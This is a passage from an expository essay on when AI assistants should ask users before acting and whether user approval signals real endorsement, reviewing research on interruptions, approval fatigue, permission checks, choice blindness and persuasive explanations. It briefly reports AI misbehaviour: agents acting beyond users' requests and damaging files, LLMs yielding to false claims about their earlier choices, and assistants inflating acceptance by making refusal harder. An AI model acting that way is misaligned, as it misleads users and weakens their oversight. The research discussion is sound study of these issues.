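| Books E | €218 | €380 | €299 |
| Books F | €262.50 | €285 | €273.75 |
| Asks, then books the better trip | €218 | €285 | €251.50 |

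If the system doesn't ask, it should book F, at an expected cost of €273.75. Asking first lowers the expected cost to €251.50, so the question is worth €22.25. If she has already booked F once, raising the probability that c is €1 to 75%, the question is worth only about €11.13, because her answer is less likely to change the booking.

The question is worth most, about €30, when the probability that c is €1 is about 32%. Booking E by mistake costs her €95 and booking F by mistake costs her €44.50, so at that probability the expected loss from booking either one is the same.

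The cost of the interruption is harder to estimate, because it includes the time people need to get back to what they were doing. Half a minute spent answering costs the traveller only 17 cents at €20 an hour, so almost any question would be worthwhile if that were the whole cost. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of AI support for programmers, cites research showing that programmers spend a lot of time rebuilding context after an interruption, and that this leads to errors and frustration. If a question costs the traveller €5 in total, the assistant should ask when the probability that c is €1 is between about 5% and 89%. Below that range it should book E without asking, and above it, it should book F without asking.

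### Mixed initiative

In interface design, this rule goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. The paper's twelve principles include allowing for uncertainty about what the user wants, considering what the user is focused on before stepping in, and weighing the benefit of a question against the risk of bothering the user needlessly.

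His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read emails as the user opened them and estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The expected value of opening the calendar automatically was

p × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if the user doesn't)

LookOut could calculate the value of asking and of doing nothing in the same way. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the calendar, but much better if they don't. The program therefore did nothing when p was low, asked when it was in the middle, and acted when it was high. The thresholds between these choices can change with the user's situation. An unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should act at a lower p. Users could also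 set the thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also studied when to step in. People spent longer on long emails before opening the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before stepping in when an email was long. If it couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. A travel assistant could similarly hold seats on both E and F until the evening, if the companies allow it. The paper explains the reasoning behind LookOut but doesn't test whether people did better with it than with a simpler rule.

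### What the calculation leaves out

The worst mistake in the table costs €95. Some mistakes are much worse because nobody can undo them, such as booking a ticket that gets the traveller to a funeral a day late. It is simpler to make the assistant ask before certain actions, however confident it is, than to enter a huge cost for such mistakes, which would make the result depend mainly on a made-up number. Where the traveller can cancel for free, the assistant can often book first and tell her afterwards.

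The calculation also leaves out her right to decide. If the assistant is 99% sure that c is €1, asking is worth only about 45 cents, but she may still want to make the choice herself because it is her money or she feels responsible for the emissions.

Another weakness is that the assistant uses its own estimates to decide whether to check them. Suppose it has misread several bookings and assigns a 95% probability to c being €1, when the evidence supports only 50%. It will value the question at about €2 and probably not ask, although the question is really worth €22.25.

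Her answers can be wrong too. If she gives the right value of c only four times out of five, the question is worth €8.30 at even odds. If the assistant already thinks there is a 75% chance that c is €1, the same question is worth nothing, because F remains the better booking whatever she says.

### Asking at a natural break

People seem to mind an interruption less when they have just finished something. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave professional developers a coding assistant that made unprompted suggestions. The developers used it in their normal work for five days, and 15 of them completed the surveys.

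Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers the assistant made after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished set of changes. They opened 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear instruction, but only 31% of the 39 that came after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits. They actively dismissed 62% of these last offers, and one developer compared them to advertising.

The gap between 52% and 46% could easily be due to chance. The offers differed in content as well as timing, since one was to review finished work and the other was to retry an edit the developer didn't want. A better test would be to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

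Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But people may ask for help mostly with harder problems, which would also explain the difference.

In earlier interviews for the same project, developers said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disliked the suggestions. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a system that adjusts its timing to developers' reactions, and cites a related finding that people often dismiss suggestions unread when an assistant offers them too readily. If the traveller closes a question about emissions while typing an email, the assistant learns that it picked a bad moment, but nothing about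 c.

### Sensors that time the help

Some researchers use sensors to choose when to interrupt. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people wore electrodes on two fingers while answering general knowledge questions in an online survey. The electrodes measured skin conductance, which rises with mental effort and stress, and the program also tracked signs of hesitation in people's mouse movements. The program offered an explanation from an LLM when its estimate of a person's mental load passed a threshold.

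The program changed the threshold after every question. In the "aligned" version, it offered help more readily after someone got a question wrong without help, and less readily after someone turned help down. Everyone used this version, a second that reversed these rules, and a third that changed the threshold at random.

| Version | Correct answers | Offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
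| Aligned | 62% | 14.0 | 68% |
| Random | 55% | 11.2 | 44% |
| Reversed | 51% | 11.5 | 39% |

The paper's abstract reports a 21% improvement, but this compares the aligned version with the 41% people scored in an initial calibration round. Compared with random timing, the improvement was 7 percentage points. People also accepted about three more explanations per round with the aligned version, so they may have done better simply because they got more help.

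All three versions used the sensors, so the experiment doesn't show whether skin conductance or mouse movements contributed anything. The program also had information on which questions were difficult and whether each answer was correct, whereas a travel assistant has no correct answers to check against.

Thirty of the 32 participants didn't find the offers disruptive. Seven found the explanations too long or imprecise, and some were frustrated because they had waited for help that never came. Similarly, if the traveller gets used to questions about emissions, she may assume they don't matter whenever the assistant doesn't ask.

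In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used glasses that record what the wearer sees and where they look. Thirty-six people each read two short passages and talked to a voice assistant after each. For one passage, the assistant had an analysis of their gaze. For the other, it had to guess from the text alone what they might find difficult.

People remembered 96.3% of the tested facts with the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% with the other. With three facts per passage, that is eight more correct answers across all 36 people. Tests of definitions and deeper understanding showed no reliable difference. Several people complained that the assistant wrongly treated rereading or skimming as a sign of difficulty. One said they had reread the parts they "understood the best".

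In early trials, the assistant interrupted people while they were reading. This frustrated them even when it had correctly identified what they were struggling with, so Danry and colleagues made it wait until the end of the passage. Gaze data helped the assistant choose what to talk about, but waiting for the end of the passage didn't require an eye tracker.

### When people approve almost everything

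AI agents often ask permission for each action, which can mean hundreds of interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. They may agree with nearly all of the requests, or they may have stopped reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

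You can't tell from an approval rate whether a user is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous. A user who reads everything and catches every dangerous request will approve 99% of requests, and a user who catches only one dangerous request in seven will approve 99.9%.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Few people would knowingly agree to such a command, so most of these approvals can't have been real agreement, and the decline suggests fatigue. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing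 most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People may also approve a request because they can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs a script that could contain anything. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, but the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often this causes trouble.

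Few of these clicks can be taken as endorsement, though all of them count as acceptance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that designers not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, and they want tools to distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the traveller refuses E one evening, she may object to that departure time and still want a fast trip.

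### Asking less often

A system can ask less often if people write rules in advance, such as "never spend more than €150 without asking". Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the rules blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the user's request than case-by-case approval or automated review did. People approved most of these actions when the agent asked, so a rule that makes the agent ask may offer little protection.

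People seem to pay more attention when they review a plan beforehand than when they approve individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual requests. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans give people much more information than the single line of code in a typical request.

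Plans can go out of date, though. Suppose the traveller approves a plan to book F for €100, and the fare rises to €130 before the assistant pays. If c is €1, A and B then have lower total costs than F. The assistant should ask again if a change like this affects which trip is best, but not if the fare rises by only €2.

Batching means covering several steps or decisions with one interruption. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules such checks during a long task. If an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of 10 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo nine steps. A check after step 5 would reduce that to four. The model balances this saving against the time each check takes.

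In an experiment with 48 people looking for errors, checks partway through a task reduced the time to complete it by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the earlier checks. A traveller deciding between E and F isn't looking for errors, but she could still save time by answering questions about three trips together. But a button that approves all three would make it easy to miss the one that matters.

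Reviewing results afterwards interrupts people least, and it works well when they can easily undo a mistake. But in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, seven of eight people were dissatisfied with checking only at the end, and one complained that the agent had wasted its time on something far from what they wanted. The main experiment didn't include approving a plan beforehand, so it doesn't show whether that works better than checks along the way.

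An agent can also ask only about risky actions. The May 2026 survey of approval designs found this approach only in research, but Anthropic's automated check is similar. It lets routine commands through and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After a block, the agent tries another way or asks the user. Such a check can't determine whether the traveller would rather save four hours or 155 kg of CO2.

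For her next few trips, the assistant could show her one plan on a Friday afternoon, then book any fares she can cancel and send her a summary. It would interrupt her only if it still couldn't predict whether she would prefer E or F and was about to buy a ticket she couldn't cancel.

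## Do people accept and endorse the choices a machine makes for them?

If a traveller doesn't reply to the summary an assistant sends after booking her trip, she may have read it and approved of the trip, or she may never have opened it. Researchers who study how people respond to a machine's choices also have difficulty telling approval from inattention, and their findings depend on what they measure.

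### What researchers measure

Suppose the assistant has booked E for her. A researcher could record any of the following.

| Measure | What the traveller does | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Following advice | Clicks "OK" when the assistant proposes E | She was busy |
| Keeping a default | Leaves E in her basket | She didn't notice that she could change it |
| Stated trust | Gives the assistant 6 out of 7 | She likes its manner |
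| Satisfaction | Says she is happy with the trip | Everything ran on time |
| Delegating again | Lets the assistant book her next trip | Booking it herself would take an hour |
| Judgement after reflection | Sees E next to B and F, and says she would still take E | The display favours E |

Only the last measure fits the first section's definition of endorsement, which requires her to be aware of the relevant trade-offs. Delegating again can also be evidence of endorsement if she has since learned about E's emissions, because that gave her a reason to stop using the assistant. Satisfaction is weaker evidence, since she never finds out what B would have been like. Trust can fall for good reasons, as it did for some people who used the recidivism interface and saw how many of the predictions were wrong.

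Rejections are just as hard to interpret. She might turn down E because she wants to make the choice herself, and then book E.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment with 16 professional air traffic controllers. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, the controller has to turn one of them or change its speed, and usually several solutions work. The researchers tested whether controllers prefer a machine that solves such conflicts the way the controllers do. The researchers call this match strategic conformance.

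The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. A few weeks later, they worked through the same traffic with a machine that appeared to propose solutions, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points so that nobody would recognise the situations. Half of the proposals were actually the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's, which also worked but differed in some way, such as which aircraft turned. Afterwards, the controllers said they hadn't recognised their own work.

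Participants accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues'. They also agreed more with their own solutions when rating them afterwards, and responded to their own about a second faster.

However, the amount of traffic made just as much difference. Controllers accepted 75% of proposals in busy traffic and 57% in light traffic, and they also rated their agreement higher in busy traffic. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate the proposals. If so, some acceptances aren't evidence that the controller agreed.

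Most surprisingly, the controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page gives 61 out of 256, or 23.8%.) They may have disliked taking advice from a machine, or from anyone. They may also have changed their minds, like the people who gave different answers about the same kidney patients on different days. The instructions probably contributed too, because they told controllers that the proposals would work but might not be the best, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

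In 2015, the same researchers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, looked for the reason in a study of 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They first had each controller solve one conflict four times. Ten of the 14 were consistent all four times by at least one definition of the same solution: turning the same aircraft, turning it in the same direction, or producing the same final arrangement. Seven always sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, but when asked later how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that arrangement and four chose the opposite.

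So a machine that copies what people do may not do what they say they want. According to the 2015 paper, some of the "own" solutions in the first experiment were averages of several attempts, so a controller who rejected one might never have solved the conflict in exactly that way.

To test for a bias against machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some proposals came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, leaving too few rejections to compare the two labels. Some admitted in a questionnaire that they had accepted proposals they disagreed with. They also rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more similar to their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. With so few people this is only a hint, but it suggests that calling a solution similar to one's own can partly be a way of expressing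 approval.

The other nine controllers were trainees. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Personal, average and optimised advice

In a larger experiment, Westin, Borst and colleagues combined similarity with explanations (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). They analysed the responses of 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions, group advice followed those of all the controllers, and optimised advice ignored their preferences and aimed for safe, short routes. The advice came with no explanation, with a diagram of the safe directions, or with the diagram and a sentence stating how far apart the aircraft would pass.

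Controllers could accept the advice as it was or change it first. One measure of disagreement is how much they changed the planned distance between the aircraft. These are the averages, in nautical miles, for the first of the two conflicts:

| Country | Personal | Group | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The Swedish controllers changed the personal advice least, and the Italians changed the optimised advice least. This doesn't necessarily mean that Italians care less about similarity, because they rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice. The personal advice relied on only six attempts at each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions, so it may not have matched how they usually worked. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and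 involved a small turn, while in Sweden it came later and kept the aircraft further apart.

Explanations had no reliable overall effect, but their effect may have depended on whether the controller liked what they showed. When given more information, controllers whose usual safety margin was close to the one in the optimised advice tended to respond as well or better, while the others tended to respond worse. In the second Italian conflict, with the full explanation, controllers whose margin was close to the advice typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 miles.

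This pattern is plausible but needs a further test. According to the paper, the comparison of the two groups covered 84 combinations of measure, conflict and explanation, and 11 showed a significant difference. About four would do so by chance, and one of the 11 differences was in the opposite direction to the pattern.

### A small adjustment

People may also accept a choice more readily if they can change it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to use nine facts about each student to predict the student's percentile in a maths test, meaning the percentage of test-takers the student had outscored. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and earned more money for more accurate predictions. They knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and had to decide whether to use it before seeing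 any of its predictions.

In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. When they could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. The second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much of this freedom people needed.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
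| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could change its predictions by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10, even though a change of 2 can do little to correct a model that is wrong by 17.5 on average. People who chose the model also used only about half to two-thirds of the change they were allowed. They seem to have wanted some influence over the predictions but not to have needed much.

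The third experiment tested whether this lasted once people had seen the model make mistakes. In a first round, the researchers assigned 818 people to use the model's predictions unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied, and equally so whether or not their adjustments were limited. Everyone then learned how accurate their predictions had been and chose a method for a second round. More than 80% used the model again in some way. Of those who had been able to adjust the predictions, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

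Having a say may have taught people to trust the model, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that part of this last difference may have another explanation. People who had to use the model unchanged made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they never learned how bad their own would have been.

The effect also occurs with human predictions. In another of their experiments, letting people adjust the predictions by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose a statistical model's predictions from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

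Using the model more improved accuracy, because the model usually predicted better than the participants. Choosing a trip is different, because no formula can establish that E is right for everybody. If the assistant lets the traveller move her departure by ten minutes, she may accept E more readily and feel more satisfied, but she will know no more about its emissions. A travel company could add such a control just to sell more of the trips it wants to sell.

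### A say in the rules

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave people a much larger say. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Sending it to the nearest one saves volunteers' time, but others may serve poorer neighbourhoods or have gone months without a donation.

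Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm for these decisions. Each participant first chose between pairs of fictional organisations 40 to 50 times, and a program estimated how much weight they gave to factors such as travel time and poverty. Many then wrote their own scoring rules. Fifteen people compared the two models of their judgement without being told which was which. Ten said the program's model represented them better, and five preferred their own rules.

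One of the five, who worked for a recipient organisation, picked rules that matched 76% of his choices in a new test over the learned model, which matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A member of staff, whose rules favoured poorer areas, picked the learned model because it gave more weight to travel time, which she considered more important in practice.

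The final algorithm combines 23 people's models by voting. Each model ranks all the organisations that could take a donation, and an organisation gets more points the higher it ranks. The participants thought staff should have the most influence, so staff models got 46% of the votes, recipients' 24%, volunteers' 19% and donors' 11%. A screen shows the charity's dispatcher the 12 organisations with the most points and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final decision.

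When participants tried this screen, all of them said that the charity's effort to include different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust. Seven wanted to see each group's first choice as well, because it often wasn't among the 12. Almost everyone was glad that a person still made the final decision.

But one volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards. She saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped make it, though she wondered whether others had put as much thought into their models. Of everyone quoted in the study, she may come closest to judging the choices with an understanding of the trade-offs, and what she learned made her views more mixed.

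Lee and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. They report that the index was 68 for the staff's actual decisions and 42 for the algorithm's, and that the algorithm's deliveries were no less efficient. Choosing randomly among the eligible organisations would have given an index of 32, so a lower index isn't automatically better.

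The interviews can't show how much participation itself contributed, because nobody judged an algorithm they hadn't helped design. Participants had also spent hours with the researchers, and one donor said he considered the algorithm fair partly because he had come to trust them. No donations in the test reached anyone, so participants couldn't judge the algorithm by its effects.

### One recommendation or several

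The charity's dispatcher sees 12 options, while the controllers saw one proposal at a time. This affects what an acceptance means. Suppose an hour is worth €20 to the traveller and a kilogram of CO2 is worth 50 cents. By the cost formula used earlier, E costs her €290 in total and F costs €272.50. If the assistant shows her only E, and she expects finding something better to take an hour, she may sensibly accept E. Accepting it means she doesn't expect to find a trip at least €20 better. If she saw E and F together, choosing F would take no extra time and save her €17.50.

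An assistant can therefore raise its acceptance rate without making better choices, simply by making them harder to refuse. Override rates are also hard to compare across systems, because refusing can take more effort with one than with another. The controllers in the first experiment rejected 34% of all proposals, but they were experts who could quickly find another solution. A traveller who would have to search several booking sites again might reject far fewer.

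People can also hold a first choice weakly, like the shoppers who switched to another camera or laptop when they saw their choice above new groups of alternatives. But the recent studies of LLM agents and assistants described earlier mostly measured what people did at the time, such as approving a command or leaving a draft unedited, not whether they later stood by it. Simulated shoppers like those in CoShop can't provide that evidence, because they never receive a product and so can't regret choosing it.

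The controller, prediction and food charity studies also didn't ask people later whether they regretted a choice. Regret would be hard to measure even for a trip, because the traveller experiences only the trip she takes. If she can cancel for free, the assistant could show her the alternatives the next day and record whether she switches. Switching would be good evidence that she didn't endorse the booking, but keeping it would be weaker evidence that she did, unless she had looked at the alternatives and switching took only one click.

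### Resemblance, a say or understanding

These studies suggest that people might accept a machine's choice because it resembles the one they would have made, because they had a say in it, or because they understood the trade-off.

The first controller experiment gives the best evidence that people are more likely to accept choices that resemble their own. The controllers didn't know that some of the solutions were theirs, so a feeling of having had a say can't explain why they accepted more of them. They may have understood their own solutions more easily, since a familiar solution is easier to check in a few seconds, and they did respond faster to their own. The experiment can't show whether they accepted these solutions because they liked what was familiar or because the merits were easier to see.

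Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments better isolate the effect of having a say. They randomly assigned who could adjust the model, gave everyone the same information about it, and had people choose whether to use it before seeing any predictions. Resemblance to people's own predictions could still matter if they expected to move the model's predictions closer to theirs, but a limit of 2 percentiles leaves little room for that. The task had no conflicting criteria, though, so the experiments don't show whether being able to make a small adjustment would lead someone to accept a trip that sacrifices something they care about.

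In the food charity project, participants' models resembled their judgement, participants had a say, and the researchers took them through graphs of the results. The interviews help explain how people reason about such an algorithm, but they can't show which of these three things made participants trust it.

The Italian and Swedish experiment varied both resemblance and understanding, so it could in principle separate their effects, but its personal advice was too unreliable to test resemblance cleanly. It measured understanding by asking controllers to rate whether they could see why the system had made a suggestion, and people can give a high rating without knowing what they would lose by following the suggestion.

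The overall acceptance rate alone can also hide the effect of understanding. Suppose the assistant offers E to 20 travellers. Ten would still want it after seeing its emissions next to those of B and F, and the other ten would not.

| What the travellers see | Acceptances among those who would still want E | Acceptances among those who would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and hours only | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
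| E next to B and F, with emissions | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

The total is the same, but the share of acceptances from people who would stand by E rises from half to 10 in 14. Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations of a robot's routes helped people in both ways. A good explanation should therefore lower acceptance when the machine has chosen badly for the person. A researcher who counts only acceptances would record this as a failure of the explanation.

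An experiment with travellers could vary all three factors independently. The assistant would propose a trip that either resembled the traveller's past bookings or didn't, let her move the departure slightly or not, and show the alternatives with their emissions or leave them out. The next day, everyone would see the full table and could switch for free. If resemblance or a small adjustment led more people to click "OK" but no more to keep the trip the next day, that factor would have increased acceptance but not endorsement.

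## Is a person's endorsement evidence that the choice was right?

Suppose the traveller looks at the full table the next day and says that E was the right trip. She may say so because E fits her values, because the assistant talked her into it, or because she glanced at the table without taking much in.

Her approval is evidence for E only if she would have been less likely to approve of a wrong choice. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

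odds after approval = odds before × (chance she approves a right choice ÷ chance she approves a wrong one)

The right trip here is the one she would choose if she understood the trade-offs and nobody was pushing her. Suppose the assistant picks the right trip 70% of the time, and she approves 95% of the right ones. If she also approves 85% of the wrong ones, her approval raises the probability that the trip was right from 70% to only about 72%. If she approves 30% of the wrong ones, the probability rises to about 88%. Her approval can't show whether E is also right for other people, who have to live with its emissions.

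Nobody can easily observe how often a person would approve a wrong choice, but psychologists have measured something similar by secretly giving people the option they had turned down.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the researcher then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, the researcher used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants objected at the time to only 13% of these swaps. In the other cases they mostly explained a choice they hadn't made, and some of their reasons could apply only to the face in their hand. Raters found these explanations as confident,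 detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

People can also endorse the opposite of a moral opinion they have just given. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 9. One was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor emails to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then turned two of the statements into their opposites but left the ratings in place, and participants read the statements aloud and defended their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Even when people had given the strongest possible rating, they missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral convictions were no better at noticing the reversals than the others.

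In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to pick the better AI response in each of 20 pairs. After four of each worker's choices, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Workers objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One worker had picked a response explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

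The workers may not have cared much which response won. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls. LLMs also classified a worker as having noticed a swap only if the worker explicitly said the response wasn't the one they had picked. Wu treats the result as a warning about training AI models on human preferences, but training software normally stores the original click, which a later swap wouldn't change. The result seems more relevant to an assistant that tells the traveller what she supposedly wanted and asks her to confirm it.

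### Noticing and saying nothing

Some people may notice a swap but not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), with 41 people who chose between colour photographs and 23 who chose between black-and-white faces. A computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to identify the affected pairs.

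| Experiment | What people chose or rated | Objected at the time | Objected or recognised the swap later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | 26% at most |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces | 60% | 72% |

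Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they didn't mention. Participants' pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they objected, which is consistent with surprise. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway.

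The estimate is less certain for faces, where people later recognised only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned and wrongly picked out about 9% of the unchanged pairs. Once people know about the swaps, they may also work out where they must have happened. But other studies have found a similar gap between the swaps people report at the time and those they report later. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people objected to 19% of swapped eyewitness identifications at the time and had detected 61% by the end. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents detected about 10% of swaps at the time and over half in retrospect.

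Silent disagreement is as much of a problem for an assistant as a failure to notice. A traveller who finds E in her basket when she expected F may think she pressed the wrong button, or that the assistant knows something she doesn't. If she says nothing, the assistant records an approval. Grassi and colleagues found that people were less likely to object when they had been unsure of their choice, so silence is least informative about close calls such as B and E.

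The reasons people give for a choice can be more informative than their failure to object to it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, a study of pensions and investments, found that 62% of the responses from people who didn't notice a swap still fitted their original preference, while 20% implied a clear change. If the traveller approves E but adds that she likes a slow journey, her reason doesn't fit E, and the assistant should ask again.

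Replacing the person with an LLM wouldn't solve the problem. Wu also had fifteen LLMs compare pairs of responses, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models almost never accepted this when they could see their earlier reasoning. When the conversation contained only their choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%, though six models still almost never did. When the experimenter instead stated the model's choice correctly but called the other response much better, the median rate of giving in across thirteen models was 91%.

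### Explanations that win people over

A good argument can also lead people to approve a wrong choice, even in an ordinary booking, where nobody swaps anything. In an influential earlier experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 participants decided whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI that was about as accurate as people working alone helped them. Some participants saw only its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the review that supported the answer or, for the logic questions, gave a short argument.

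The AI's explanations didn't make people's final answers more accurate. On beer reviews, people got 89% right without explanations and 88% with them, while the AI alone got 84%. People accepted the AI's answer more often when they saw an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues think the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

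The robot explanations that Sukkerd and colleagues tested had a better effect, perhaps because they included figures for other routes, which let people check whether the robot's choice suited them. Highlighted words mainly support one answer. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer. People then followed the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final answers were no more accurate. The extra highlighting may have made them more suspicious without helping them tell which answer was right.

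### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people examine advice more carefully. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to interrupt quick, automatic decisions. They had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

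When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design chose to remove the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing only partly offset the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions.

Across all questions, the group with forcing was about as accurate (57%) as the group without it (56%), so forcing may have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, perhaps because they rejected some good advice.

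The paper also reports that people liked the more effective designs less. The averages support this only weakly, because neither trust (3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, on a scale from 1 to 5) nor willingness to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78) differed reliably. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted or liked their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that keeps the version with the best ratings could therefore be keeping the one whose users catch the fewest of the AI's mistakes.

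Neither experiment used a conversational LLM. An assistant that can answer follow-up questions might help the traveller find a mistake, but it could also keep arguing until she gives in.

### Evidence for and against

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes the usual approach to explaining AI advice as "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI. The machine can rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to make a recommendation. The person decides which option to examine, and the machine gives the evidence for and against it.

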